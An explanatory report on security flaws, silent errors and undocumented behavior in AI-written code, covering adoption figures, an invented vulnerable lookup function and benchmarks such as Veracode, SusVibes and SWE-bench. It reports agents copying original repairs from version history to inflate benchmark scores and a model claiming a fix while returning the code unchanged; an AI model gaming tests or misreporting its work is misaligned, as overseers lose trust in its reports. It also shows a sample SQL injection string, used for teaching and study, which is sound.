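# Evidence on hidden flaws and unexpected behavior in AI-written code

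## Three kinds of hidden flaw and the checks that may catch them

AI-written code is source code that a language model produces from a person's instructions or from the surrounding code. It makes up a large and growing share of new software. Developers accept much of it after running some tests and reading it briefly. Some flaws get past those checks: security holes, wrong results that trigger no warning, and behavior that nobody asked for. Human programmers left flaws like these in their work long before AI tools existed. Researchers want to know whether AI-written software has more of them when it goes into use, which depends on the checks as much as on the code.

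### From a request to software in use

An AI coding assistant runs inside a developer's code editor. It sends the surrounding lines, and perhaps a typed question, to a language model and displays the model's suggestion, which the developer accepts, edits or rejects. A coding agent works with much less direction. The developer describes a task, and the agent searches the project's files, drafts a plan, edits the code, runs commands and uses any error messages to revise its work, often until every test passes. The developer therefore sees an assistant's code piece by piece, but may first see an agent's code as several hundred lines that have already been tested.

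Anthropic, an AI company, describes this change in its own engineering in *When AI builds itself*. Its employees at first pasted short snippets from chatbots into their editors. From 2025, agents wrote and edited whole files, and they now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

The code then goes through much the same steps before it is used, whichever tool produced it. The developer or the agent records the change as a commit, an entry in the project's version history with an author and a message. One or more commits go into a pull request, a proposal to change the shared code, with a written description. Automated checks run on the proposal, a colleague may read it and ask for corrections, and someone merges it into the main code base. The team later releases the merged code, and people start to depend on it.

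*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data from more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, estimates that autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised the number of commits by a cumulative 40%, 140% and 180%, respectively. The 180% increase in commits corresponded to only a 50% increase in projects, so the number of flaws per commit is a poor guide to how many flaws are in the software people use.

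The best recent estimate of the share of new code that AI writes is 52.7%, for April to June 2026. It comes from DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) and covers more than 500 organizations, where the share was 24% in the last quarter of 2025. All of them use software that DX sells for measuring the work of engineering teams. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), which gave a preliminary figure of 51.9%, explains that developers estimate the share themselves, counting code that AI generated and nobody substantially rewrote. DX interprets their answers as the proportion of coding work they hand to AI, rather than a count of lines. It has also published two different figures for January to March 2026, 27.4% and 34%. The data therefore support only a rough estimate that AI writes about half of new code at companies like these.

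Other counts differ widely from one half, partly because they measure different things. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next '26*, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75%, all of it approved by engineers, and Anthropic reported a share of more than 80% for its merged code in May 2026. Both companies build AI coding tools. For public code, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognize AI-generated functions and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates that figure to the end of 2024. Counts based on explicit labels are much lower. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched 5,682 repositories behind widely used software packages and found a declared AI contribution in 5.32% of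 commits from July 2026. That figure is a minimum, because developers can use AI without labeling it.

### Hidden from which check?

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something its owner forbids. A silent error is a wrong result or a broken function that produces no crash, warning or other visible sign. Undocumented behavior is anything the code does that is in neither the request nor the accompanying description. These categories overlap, since undocumented behavior may also be a vulnerability.

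These flaws are hidden only from particular checks, and another check may easily reveal them. The most basic check is whether a program compiles, meaning that a computer can translate it into something that runs. Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, reports that the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models and found that their code compiled almost every time but passed its security tests only 56% of the time. Veracode sells such tests, so it has an interest in the result, but the gap is wide enough to show that code can compile and still have security flaws.

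A scanner can also catch a mistake that running the code misses. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that the AI tool GitHub Copilot made to a test script in librealsense, an Intel project. Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. Python reports an undefined name only when the program reaches the line that uses it, so a run that stops earlier gives no warning. A scanner that lists undefined names can find the mistake without running the program. The mistake stayed in the repository for more than three weeks before a maintainer defined the constant.

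### An account lookup that passes its tests

An invented example shows how all three kinds of flaw can fit into a few lines. A shop asks a coding agent for a function that takes an email address and returns the matching customer accounts. Other programs will call the function, and they must present the shop's access key. The agent submits this:

```python
import os

ACCESS_KEY = os.environ.get("ACCESS_KEY", "changeme")

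def find_accounts(db, email, key):
    if key != ACCESS_KEY:
        raise PermissionError("wrong key")
    query = "SELECT id, name FROM accounts WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    try:
        return db.execute(query).fetchall()
    except Exception:
        return []
```

The pull request description reads, "Adds account lookup by email, with access-key check. All tests pass." The three tests check that a known address returns the right account, an unknown address returns an empty list, and a caller with a wrong key gets an error.

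The line that builds the database query is vulnerable because it pastes whatever a customer typed as their email address on the shop's sign-in page straight into the command. Someone who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address changes the meaning of the command. The database then looks for accounts whose address is blank or for which 1 equals 1. Because 1 always equals 1, it returns every account in the shop. The standard fix is to send the address to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats it as an instruction.

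Security specialists call this SQL injection, and it is listed as CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of weakness in software and hardware. MITRE's *New to CWE* describes the catalogue as a community-developed list. MITRE created it in 2006, and it has grown to nearly 1,000 entries. A separate register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), records individual vulnerabilities in particular products. PentesterLab's *CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration)* gives the example of a well-known flaw in the logging program Log4j, which is recorded as CVE-2021-44228 and belongs to the weakness type CWE-917. The shop's function would have a CWE type from the day the agent wrote it, but it would get a CVE number only if somebody found the flaw in a released product and reported it.

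The silent error is in the last two lines. If the database is down, the function catches the failure and returns an empty list, which is also what it returns when no account exists. The sign-in page then shows existing customers a message saying they have no account.

The undocumented behavior is on the third line of the file. The program reads its access key from a setting on the machine where it runs, and if that setting is missing, it uses the word "changeme". Nobody asked for this fallback, and the description omits it. An agent could easily add one while testing on a machine with no key, because the tests pass with the fallback, while a stricter version would stop with an error.

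### Which check catches which flaw

| Flaw in the function | Tests | Static analysis | Human review | Use in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query built from raw input | No | Likely | Likely | Seldom before an attack |
| Empty list when the database fails | No | In part | Possible | Likely, but late |
| Built-in default key | No | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |

A test suite is a set of automated checks that run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. It covers the inputs its author thought of. None of the shop's three tests sends a quotation mark or disconnects the database. The tests also read the correct key from the program's own setting, so they pass whatever the key is. Two more tests would expose the injection and the false "no account", but their author would have to suspect the problems first. When the same agent writes the function and its tests,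 a case it overlooks in one is likely to be missing from the other.

Static analysis is automatic inspection of source code for known flaw patterns, without running it. A security scanner has a good chance of flagging a query built by joining text and a variable, which is one of the oldest known patterns. The other two flaws are harder to detect this way. Pylint, a common analysis tool for Python, warns about code that catches every kind of error, as this function does. But the warning concerns style, and no general rule can establish that an empty list is the wrong result for this shop. Some scanners search source code for passwords and keys, but many look for long random strings and may miss an ordinary word like "changeme".

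Scanners also produce false positives, which are warnings about flaws that are not there. One of the real cases in Liu and colleagues is borderline. In a project called hysteria2, Copilot had written a line that passed a command to the operating system with a setting that permits injection if user input reaches the command. A later commit removed the setting. The command was fixed text with no user input, so the alert was a fair warning about a bad habit but a false positive as a report of a flaw that an attacker could exploit at the time. Researchers who count alerts have to decide whether they are counting risky habits or exploitable flaws.

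Human review is the best check for comparing code with what somebody wanted. A reviewer who knows databases would probably notice the problem with the query. The empty list takes more thought, because the reviewer has to work out what the sign-in page will do with it. Anyone who compares the file with the original request can see the default key, but the description gives no reason to look for it.

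All of that depends on a careful reader. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined merged pull requests in open-source AI projects up to June 2026. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI use, but less than 30% of those from accounts that submit changes in bulk with automation tools. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code also fell, to 36% of the early-2024 rate for pull requests with traces of AI and to 46% for the rest. This decline only suggests that reviewers became less attentive, because wordier code would also lower the rate. Reviewers do have more to read, since the median pull request grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026, according to DX.

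Normal use exposes the flaws that cause someone trouble. During a database outage, customers will complain that their accounts have vanished, and an engineer will eventually trace the complaints to this function, but slowly, because the function kept no record of the failure. The injection flaw causes almost no trouble until an attacker tries it, except when a customer has an address like o'brien@example.com. That address triggers two flaws, because the apostrophe breaks the query and the function then turns the resulting error into "no account". If the program had crashed instead, the error message would have led an engineer straight to the vulnerability. The default key is used only if the operators forget to supply their own. Everything still works in that case, but the function accepts "changeme" from anyone who has seen the source code.

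### Four quantities

To judge how much hidden hazard AI-written code carries, one would need to know how often flaws get into it, what share of them the checks catch, and how much harm the remainder do. For one kind of flaw, let *n* be the number introduced per thousand changes, *c* the share caught before release and *h* the average harm from a flaw that gets through. The hidden hazard per thousand changes is then

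*n* × (1 − *c*) × *h*,

and the total is the sum over all kinds of flaw. It has to be a sum, because the catch rate differs so much from one kind to another, as the lookup function shows. The fourth quantity is the human baseline: the same three figures for code that people write.

A difference in *n*, the first figure, doesn't by itself show which code is safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI-written code starts with 12 flaws per thousand changes and human-written code with 8, and that an average flaw does equal harm in both. If the checks catch 75% of the AI's flaws and 50% of the human ones, 3 remain in the AI-written code and 4 in the human-written code, so the AI-written code is somewhat safer. If those percentages are swapped, 6 remain in the AI-written code and 2 in the human-written code, so the AI-written code is three times as hazardous.

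Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, even if AI-written code had no more hidden flaws per line than human-written code, far more flaws would enter the code base each day.

Most studies measure only *n*. A researcher can scan generated code and count its flaws in an afternoon, but measuring the catch rate requires a full list of flaws, including those that no check has found, and estimating that list is a separate statistical problem. Companies have published a little of the remaining data. Anthropic calculated that automated review by its model Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That figure covers only bugs that caused an incident and were then traced, so it would leave out a default key that no one has yet abused.

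On harm, Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* quotes Pichai as saying that in the four weeks after Google introduced its internal coding agent, Argon, engineers submitted 30% more changes and reversed about a third fewer. Reversals reflect only the problems someone noticed, and slow problems may take longer than four weeks to notice. For the human baseline, Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026. This is an opinion about quality and doesn't give a value for *n*, *c* or *h*.

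## Laboratory tests of the security of generated code

Most published figures on the security of AI-written code come from laboratory tests, in which a researcher gives a model a set of programming tasks and counts how often the resulting code contains a vulnerability. The researcher nearly always chooses tasks that invite a vulnerability, so the results don't directly measure *n*, the rate at which flaws enter new code. A failure rate of 40%, for example, means that the code was vulnerable on 40% of those tasks. The rate for ordinary code could be far lower, because much of it never handles a password, a database query or an untrusted file.

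*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that such tests also typically examine generated code without a matching human-written version. They are therefore less useful for comparing models with people than for tracking successive models on the same tasks and finding which types of flaw the models avoid.

### Completing a single function

The best-known early figure comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), which found about 40% of 1,689 programs completed by GitHub Copilot to be vulnerable. The researchers wrote 89 unfinished programs, based mainly on MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous weakness types, and designed each so that a naive but working completion could contain the weakness being tested. Copilot offered up to 25 completions for each program, and the researchers discarded any that would not compile. They checked most of the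 rest with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, and manually reviewed the code that CodeQL could not assess.

The researchers checked the code in each scenario only for the weakness that scenario was meant to test, so the 40% figure leaves out any other flaws in the same code. They did not check whether the programs worked or whether an attacker could exploit them. Even so, the choice of scenarios probably affects the figure more than anything else.

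Copilot was then a preview product, and the number is now mainly of historical interest, but later tests have used a similar design. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) is a targeted replication of the study, and Veracode has run a series of such tests since 2025.

Each of Veracode's 80 tasks is a function with a comment describing what it should do, and the model writes the body. Veracode's first report, *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, gives the example of a database query. The model can build it unsafely, by joining strings as in the shop's account lookup, or safely, with the standard fix, known as a prepared statement. The comment leaves that choice open. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), there are five tasks for every combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weakness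 types:

- SQL injection
- insecure encryption methods
- cross-site scripting, in which a web page displays a user's text without neutralizing it, so that other visitors' browsers may run it as a program
- log injection, in which an attacker's text goes unfiltered into a log file and can forge entries there

Veracode judges the results with the scanner it sells.

The average pass rate barely changed for a long time, standing at 55% in the spring of 2026 and 56% in the summer. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* reports that it rose to 62% in October, when Veracode tested 18 models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol tied for first at 73%. The summer edition covered 11 new models, so part of the rise may be due to a different selection of models.

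The top score has changed less than the average. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 as the summer leader with 68%, while its *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) puts the previous year's leader at 72%. The test has 80 tasks, so the gap is about three tasks. The best models of October 2026 were therefore about as good on this test as the best of 2025. Size made almost no difference in the summer edition, where large models averaged 53% and small ones 51%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, did slightly better than the rest, with 56% against 51%.

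Most of October's gain came from cross-site scripting. TechRadar gives the new pass rate there as 18%, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The rate was already 15% in the spring, and a three-point rise in one of four equally weighted categories would add less than one point to the average. A rise of 18 points would account for four and a half of the six points gained, so that is probably what Veracode found. Veracode also changed its explanation. In the spring it said that models can avoid cross-site scripting, like log injection, only by tracing data through a program, but in October it called cross-site scripting the easiest flaw to fix by recognizing patterns.

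The average also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. In the spring, models passed 82% of the SQL injection tasks and 86% of the encryption tasks, but only 15% of the cross-site scripting tasks and 13% of the log injection tasks. A test with only the first two types would have produced a pass rate of about 84%, and one with only the last two about 14%. None of these figures, including the 62% average, is a pass rate for ordinary code.

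### Adding a feature to a real project

Coding agents usually change a large program that already exists. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark for this kind of work. Each task starts from a commit that repaired a vulnerability in an open-source Python project and added tests for it. The researchers go back to the version just before the repair and have an AI agent delete the feature that contained the flaw. Another agent writes a request for the missing feature that doesn't mention the flaw. The agent under test must then write the feature again. The project's older tests check whether the feature works, and the tests from the repair check whether the old vulnerability has returned.

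If the shop had fixed its account lookup and added a test that sends a quotation mark, a SusVibes task would delete the function, have an AI write a new account lookup, and run that test on the new code.

The researchers began with about 20,000 records of repairs and ended with 186 tasks from 100 projects, covering 79 CWE types. The reference solutions change 175 lines on average. In the researchers' own runs, SWE-agent, an open-source agent program, produced working code more often with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet than any other combination did. Its code worked for 57.0% of the tasks, but was both working and secure for only 11.8%. In one failure, an agent using a different model rewrote the code that restores a website user's login session. The new code recorded when the session began and how long it should last, but never checked whether that time had run out, so a stolen login cookie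 would keep working long after it should have expired.

SusVibes can't show whether agents write more or less secure code than people, because it includes only features that a human developer first implemented insecurely. The original developers would therefore score zero on security. This selection also makes the tasks much harder than Veracode's. In *Agent Security League*, Compagna (2026) ran 13 combinations of agent and model on SusVibes, and on average they produced working and secure code for only 5.9% of the injection tasks. At around the same time, the models Veracode tested passed 82% of its SQL injection tasks. SusVibes also includes other types of injection and requires working code, but much of the difference probably comes from selecting tasks that a developer had already got wrong.

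Ilya Kabanov, an independent researcher, reran SusVibes in 2026 on four newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. He also reran CyberSecEval, an older benchmark that tests only the security of short snippets and has results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023. Checkmarx, which sells application security products, initiated and paid for the study, but states in *Capability Without Security* that Kabanov's organization kept full control of the design and conclusions. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that, on 200 repository tasks, the models wrote working code 83% to 95% of the time and code that was both working and secure 24% to 36% of the time. Checkmarx instead describes the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code, which would lower the share of all tasks to somewhere between 20% and 34%.

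Earlier SusVibes results contradict Express Computer's description of the security result as flat from one generation to the next. In the study, older models produced working code 44% to 61% of the time, which matches Claude 4 Sonnet's scores in the first version of the benchmark. Those runs produced code that both worked and was secure 6.0% to 12.5% of the time. A range of 24% to 36% is about three times as high.

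Scores on this benchmark can also rise for reasons unrelated to skill. Compagna works for Endor Labs, a security vendor that keeps a public ranking of agents on SusVibes. In Endor's early runs, agents searched the project's version history, found the original repair and copied it. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 did this on 163 of 200 tasks, and its score for working and secure code fell from 64% to 1.5% when Endor removed those solutions. Endor now hides the history, forbids agents from looking up repairs, and rejects solutions that a model has evidently memorized in training.

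Some of the tests had the opposite fault and rejected secure code. One required the exact wording of an error message from the original repair. Endor excludes 21 of the 200 tasks for reasons like this. Zhao and colleagues later had five engineers check every security test, which reduced the benchmark from 200 tasks to 186.

Newer models scored higher in Endor's tests during 2026. In April, *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records in the Agent Security League* (Haynes, 2026) announced the first score above 20%, and in September, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reported scores of 34.1% and 37.4%.

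| Model and agent program | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 20.7% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | Compagna |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 62.6% | 17.3% | 27.7% | Compagna |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% | Haynes |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% | Haynes |
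| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% | Haynes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% | Haynes |

More than half of the working solutions from the best models still failed the security tests. Small differences between rows mean little, since Compagna recommends allowing 2 to 3 points of uncertainty on any score. Scores also depend on the agent program. Claude Fable 5.0 scored 19.6% in Claude Code but 29% in Cursor, according to Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two*. They depend too on the treatment of memorized solutions, which Endor counts as failures even though the model might have solved the task without its memory. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) also gives the scores with those solutions left in, where Claude Opus 5 leads Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3%.

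Endor and Checkmarx both gain from alarming results, but academic researchers find a similar gap. The systematic review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that even the best agent produced few solutions that were both correct and secure on SecureVibeBench, another benchmark built from real repositories.

### Building a whole application

*BaxBench* (2025), supported by European and Swiss public funds, is the main academic test at this scale. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. In each, a model writes a complete backend, the part of an application that runs on the server. The researchers then attack the running program with expert-designed exploits. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, the attacks succeeded on around half of the programs that worked correctly.

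A successful attack is stronger evidence than a scanner's warning because it shows that the flaw can be exploited. But the figure covers only programs that worked, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on secure code generation, points out that many systems at this scale fail to run. A program that survives the attacks may still have flaws that none of them targeted.

Security companies have run tests that are less controlled but look more like commercial development. DryRun Security, which sells an automated code reviewer, had three agents (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) each build a family web application and a browser game, one pull request at a time. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that DryRun's product found at least one security issue in 26 of the 30 pull requests (87%).

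That percentage depends on how the agents divided their work. If they had split the same code into twice as many pull requests, a smaller share would probably have contained an issue. The product listed 143 issues during development, but only 53 in the final scans of the six applications. Either the agents removed some or repeated scans counted the same issue more than once. The web application had nine issues before the agents started, and Codex's version finished with eight. The game's results are easier to interpret because it started with no issues, and its three versions ended with six, seven and eight.

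Theori, which sells a platform that tests applications by attacking them, used five models from Anthropic and OpenAI to build 28 applications. Some were built from a specification, some from a casual request, and others by rewriting an old code base. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* reports that the platform produced 8,827 detections. After Theori merged duplicates and confirmed flaws with working attacks, 434 remained, or about 15 per application. The raw count was therefore a misleading measure of how many flaws the applications had, but the false positive rate is unknown because nobody has published how many detections were duplicates.

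Theori's researchers expected injection flaws to be widespread but found very few. The models used prepared statements without being asked and cleaned up users' input. Cross-site scripting was also rare, although models had failed most of Veracode's tasks on it. One likely reason for the difference is that modern web frameworks neutralize users' text by default, while a function on its own has no framework to do this.

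The most common problem, at 21% of the confirmed flaws, was a missing limit on resources. An application might accept unlimited requests or try to return an entire database at once, so an attacker could overload the server or run up a large bill. Passwords and keys in the source code, including default keys like the shop's "changeme", made up nearly half of the critical flaws. There were also many access-control flaws, which let users reach data they shouldn't see. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes an earlier academic study of web code from five assistants that found similar weak points, including login and session handling.

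### One-line flaws and system-wide rules

Whether a database query is safe depends on how one line of code joins its parts, so a model can process the whole problem at once. Its training data also includes many examples of the safe version. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, thinks models now avoid the well-known flaws because these are simpler and take less context to recognize and fix.

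A rule such as "customers may see only their own orders" is different. It has to hold at every endpoint, meaning every address at which the application accepts requests. Where the rule is missing, no line looks wrong, because the flaw is the absence of a line. Suppose that the rule applies at *k* endpoints and that the author forgets it at each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one gap is then

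1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 10% for an application with 10 endpoints and 95% for one with 300. The same arithmetic applies to human programmers, so a large application can easily have such gaps even if its author is very careful.

In DryRun's game, for example, all three agents wrote a correct login check for ordinary web requests, but none applied it to WebSocket connections, a separate channel the game used for live data. Every code base also contained a component for limiting the number of requests, but no agent connected it to the application. Someone who read only the login check or the request limiter would find nothing wrong with it.

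Resource limits add another difficulty because the code may not contain the information the model needs to set them. A sensible limit depends on how many requests the service is likely to receive, or how large an uploaded file can reasonably be.

An agent can sometimes work out a system-wide rule by reading enough of the program. One SusVibes task concerns Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. Home Assistant had once published its error log through a standard file-serving shortcut that skipped the login check, so anyone on the network could read the log. Compagna reports that Fable 5.1 read the relevant code for 38 turns before it changed anything. By turn 24 it had noticed that files served this way bypass the check, and it later wrote a version that required a login.

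The evidence that access-control flaws become more common as programs get larger is still weak. In Theori's small applications, 11% of the flaws let users reach data beyond their permissions, compared with 28% in a large content management system that the models had rewritten. These are shares of all flaws, so the 28% could be higher partly because other flaws were rarer. That figure also comes from a single system, which differed from the small applications in more than size.

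SusVibes also provides mixed evidence on whether agents write less secure code when a feature extends over several files. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 23% of the working solutions to single-file tasks were secure, compared with about 10% for tasks that involved more files, but that 10% represents only two solutions. With Gemini 3 Pro, the shares were almost equal, at 35% and 33%. Both models produced working code much less often when a task involved more than one file.

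### Asking for secure code

Reminding a model to write secure code adds little on repository tasks. Kabanov found that an instruction to follow security best practices raised the share of working and secure solutions by 1 to 8 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues included a similar reminder in their main experiments, so the 11.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet was measured with one.

They also told the agent which type of weakness the task involved, which raised the score from 11.8% to 15.1%. That gain of about six tasks is not much more than the usual uncertainty. Having the agent pick the likely weaknesses from a list raised the score to 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell from 57% to 50%. Some insecure solutions became secure, while some that had been both working and secure stopped working.

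Changing the procedure helped more. Kabanov had models write a threat model, a list of the ways an attacker might misuse the feature, before writing any code. This raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure to 43–49%. Adding a separate security review afterward raised it to 47–56%, using four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. Setting the models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. In several cases a model listed the right defense in its threat model but left it out of the code. *SoK* calls this general problem the knowledge-actuation gap.

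Some of the remaining failures may be due to the tasks. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gave a model the written security requirements that applied to each task, instead of a general reminder. On the DualGauge benchmark, the share of tasks that passed every security test rose from 44.1% (26 of 59) to 78.0% (46 of 59). The share of tasks for which the code both worked and was secure did not rise significantly on DualGauge or BaxBench.

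The main reason was that the stricter code failed functional tests that assumed values the task had never stated. For example, a test might create a user with a short password, which the stricter program rejects. A developer would probably accept the rejection and correct the test, but the benchmark counts the program as not working. Scores that combine function and security can therefore understate how much clear requirements help. The experiment can't show by how much, because it had only 59 tasks and one attempt at each.

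## Repairs and features that look finished but are wrong

A coding agent usually ends a job by submitting a change and reporting that the work is done. Most of the evidence on whether such changes are correct comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of one report and the code from before the developers addressed it. It writes a patch, a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of those tests come from the developers' fix and fail until the problem is solved, while others check that the rest of the program still works. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 tasks for fairness and kept 500, which make up SWE-bench Verified.

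### Wrong on every run

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) tested four models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each model five times per task. GPT-5 submitted a patch on all 250 runs, but only 44% of the patches passed the tests. On 19 tasks, it submitted a patch on every run and all five failed. Mehta, a researcher at the software company Snowflake, calls this pattern silent semantic failure.

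| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs that passed | Tasks with five failed patches | Share of all failed runs that fell on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

A team that monitored only whether the agent finished would miss all of GPT-5's failures. It would also rank Gemini last for submitting nothing on 30% of its runs, even though Gemini solved more tasks than GPT-5.

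Mehta identified these errors using the project's tests, but when developers fixed each bug, they also wrote the tests that catch them. A team that gives an agent a new bug report has only the older tests, which check the old behavior and may well pass even if the agent's fix is wrong.

The model's own account of its work is also an unreliable check. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to reproduce 212 small commits from eight C projects. In one case, GPT-4o was given three functions to repair because they could crash on a missing key. It returned all three unchanged, with a statement that the problem was fixed. Where the researchers could run a project's test suite, 72% to 87% of the patches passed, depending on the model. The rest included partial fixes, empty patches and patches that deleted unrelated code. The models were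 fairly weak and had one attempt each with no tools, so current agents would probably do better.

Mehta also found that a model's failed patches for the same task were much more alike than patches from different tasks. For GPT-5, the average textual similarity was 0.27, compared with 0.01 across tasks. Mehta concludes that the model misreads the report in the same way each time, but the comparison is weak evidence because any two patches for one task are likely to edit the same lines. Across all 50 tasks, GPT-5's patches scored 0.29 on what appears to be the same measure, so its failed patches were no more alike than its patches in general. Still, rerunning an agent and comparing its answers won't expose an error that it repeats.

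Two changes to the instructions made little difference. When Mehta told the models to state their understanding of the bug and their plan before editing, Claude stayed at 65% and GPT-5 went from 44% to 46%. Telling GPT-5 to write a failing test first left it at 44%. With that instruction, GPT-5 did better on three of the five projects and worse on the other two, where Mehta thinks writing the test used up effort the harder tasks needed.

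In another experiment, Mehta applied the developers' fix to ten tasks and then gave the models the original bug reports. The right response was to submit no change, but all four models edited the correct code, on 60% of runs for GPT-5 and as many as 90% for the others. The experiment counted any edit, so it doesn't show how often the edits did harm, and a bug report is itself a strong hint that something needs changing. But a needless edit that breaks nothing will pass every test, so only a reviewer is likely to question it.

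### Security repairs that leave the program open to attack

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that functional tests miss. They ran seven agent frameworks (programs that guide one or more language models through a coding job) on 150 tasks, which produced 1,030 usable runs. Each task was to write a secure version of insecure code or to repair a known vulnerability.

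The researchers checked that each patch was valid Python and ran whatever functional tests were available. They also ran the security scanner Bandit and calculated a risk score, which rose when the code contained both user input and a dangerous operation. They found 252 patches that passed the first two checks but were flagged by Bandit or the risk score. After reading all of these, they confirmed 170 as real failures and dismissed the other 82 as false positives.

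In one task, a program built an operating-system command from outside input and ran it, so an attacker could add their own command. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables but kept the call that ran the command. The functional tests passed because they used only harmless input, but the scanner then flagged the call. A similar repair to the shop's account lookup would limit the length of the email address. The attacker's text, `' OR '1'='1`, has only 11 characters, so it would fit within any limit that allows ordinary addresses.

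Bai and colleagues divided the 170 failures into three groups:

- **Omission (48.2%):** the agent left out a necessary protection, most often by keeping a dangerous call, as in the example.
- **Introduction (30.6%):** the repair created a new vulnerability, such as a secret key written into the code.
- **Inadequacy (21.2%):** the agent added a protection that an attacker could get around, such as a file-path check that compares text without working out where the path leads.

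Inadequate protections had the highest average risk score. They may also be the most likely to mislead a reviewer, because the agent has visibly done something about the problem. However, the score comes from matching patterns in the code, and the researchers didn't attack the programs.

Some of the frameworks have one AI agent review another's work, and in the confirmed cases these reviewers rarely flagged the flaw. This is little evidence of how good they are, because the 170 confirmed cases include only patches that were still flawed at the end, not those where a reviewer caught the flaw and the agent repaired it.

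The 170 failures make up 16.5% of the runs, but this is not a failure rate for coding agents in general, because every framework used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and all the tasks concerned security. The researchers also chose some of the later tasks to find more examples of particular failures. On the other hand, they didn't read patches that neither the scanner nor the risk score flagged, so the count omits any flaws in those patches. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced the same type of weakness, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 failures. A second framework that runs the same model may therefore be a poor check on the first.

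### Wrong patches that pass the tests

The tests in SWE-bench can also miss ordinary errors, because developers wrote most of them to confirm one particular fix. Several groups have regraded passing patches to find out how often this happens. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write more tests, which exposed 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct.

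*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) finds that 7.8% of patches from three tools counted as correct even though they failed tests the project's developers had written. An automated search also found that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. Such a difference is not always an error, but on inspection the researchers judged 28.6% of the differing patches to be certainly wrong, which would be about 8.5% of all passing patches.

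Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a much higher share in *SWE-ABS*. Their system first writes tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never run. It then has a model produce wrong versions of the developers' fix that still pass, and writes more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

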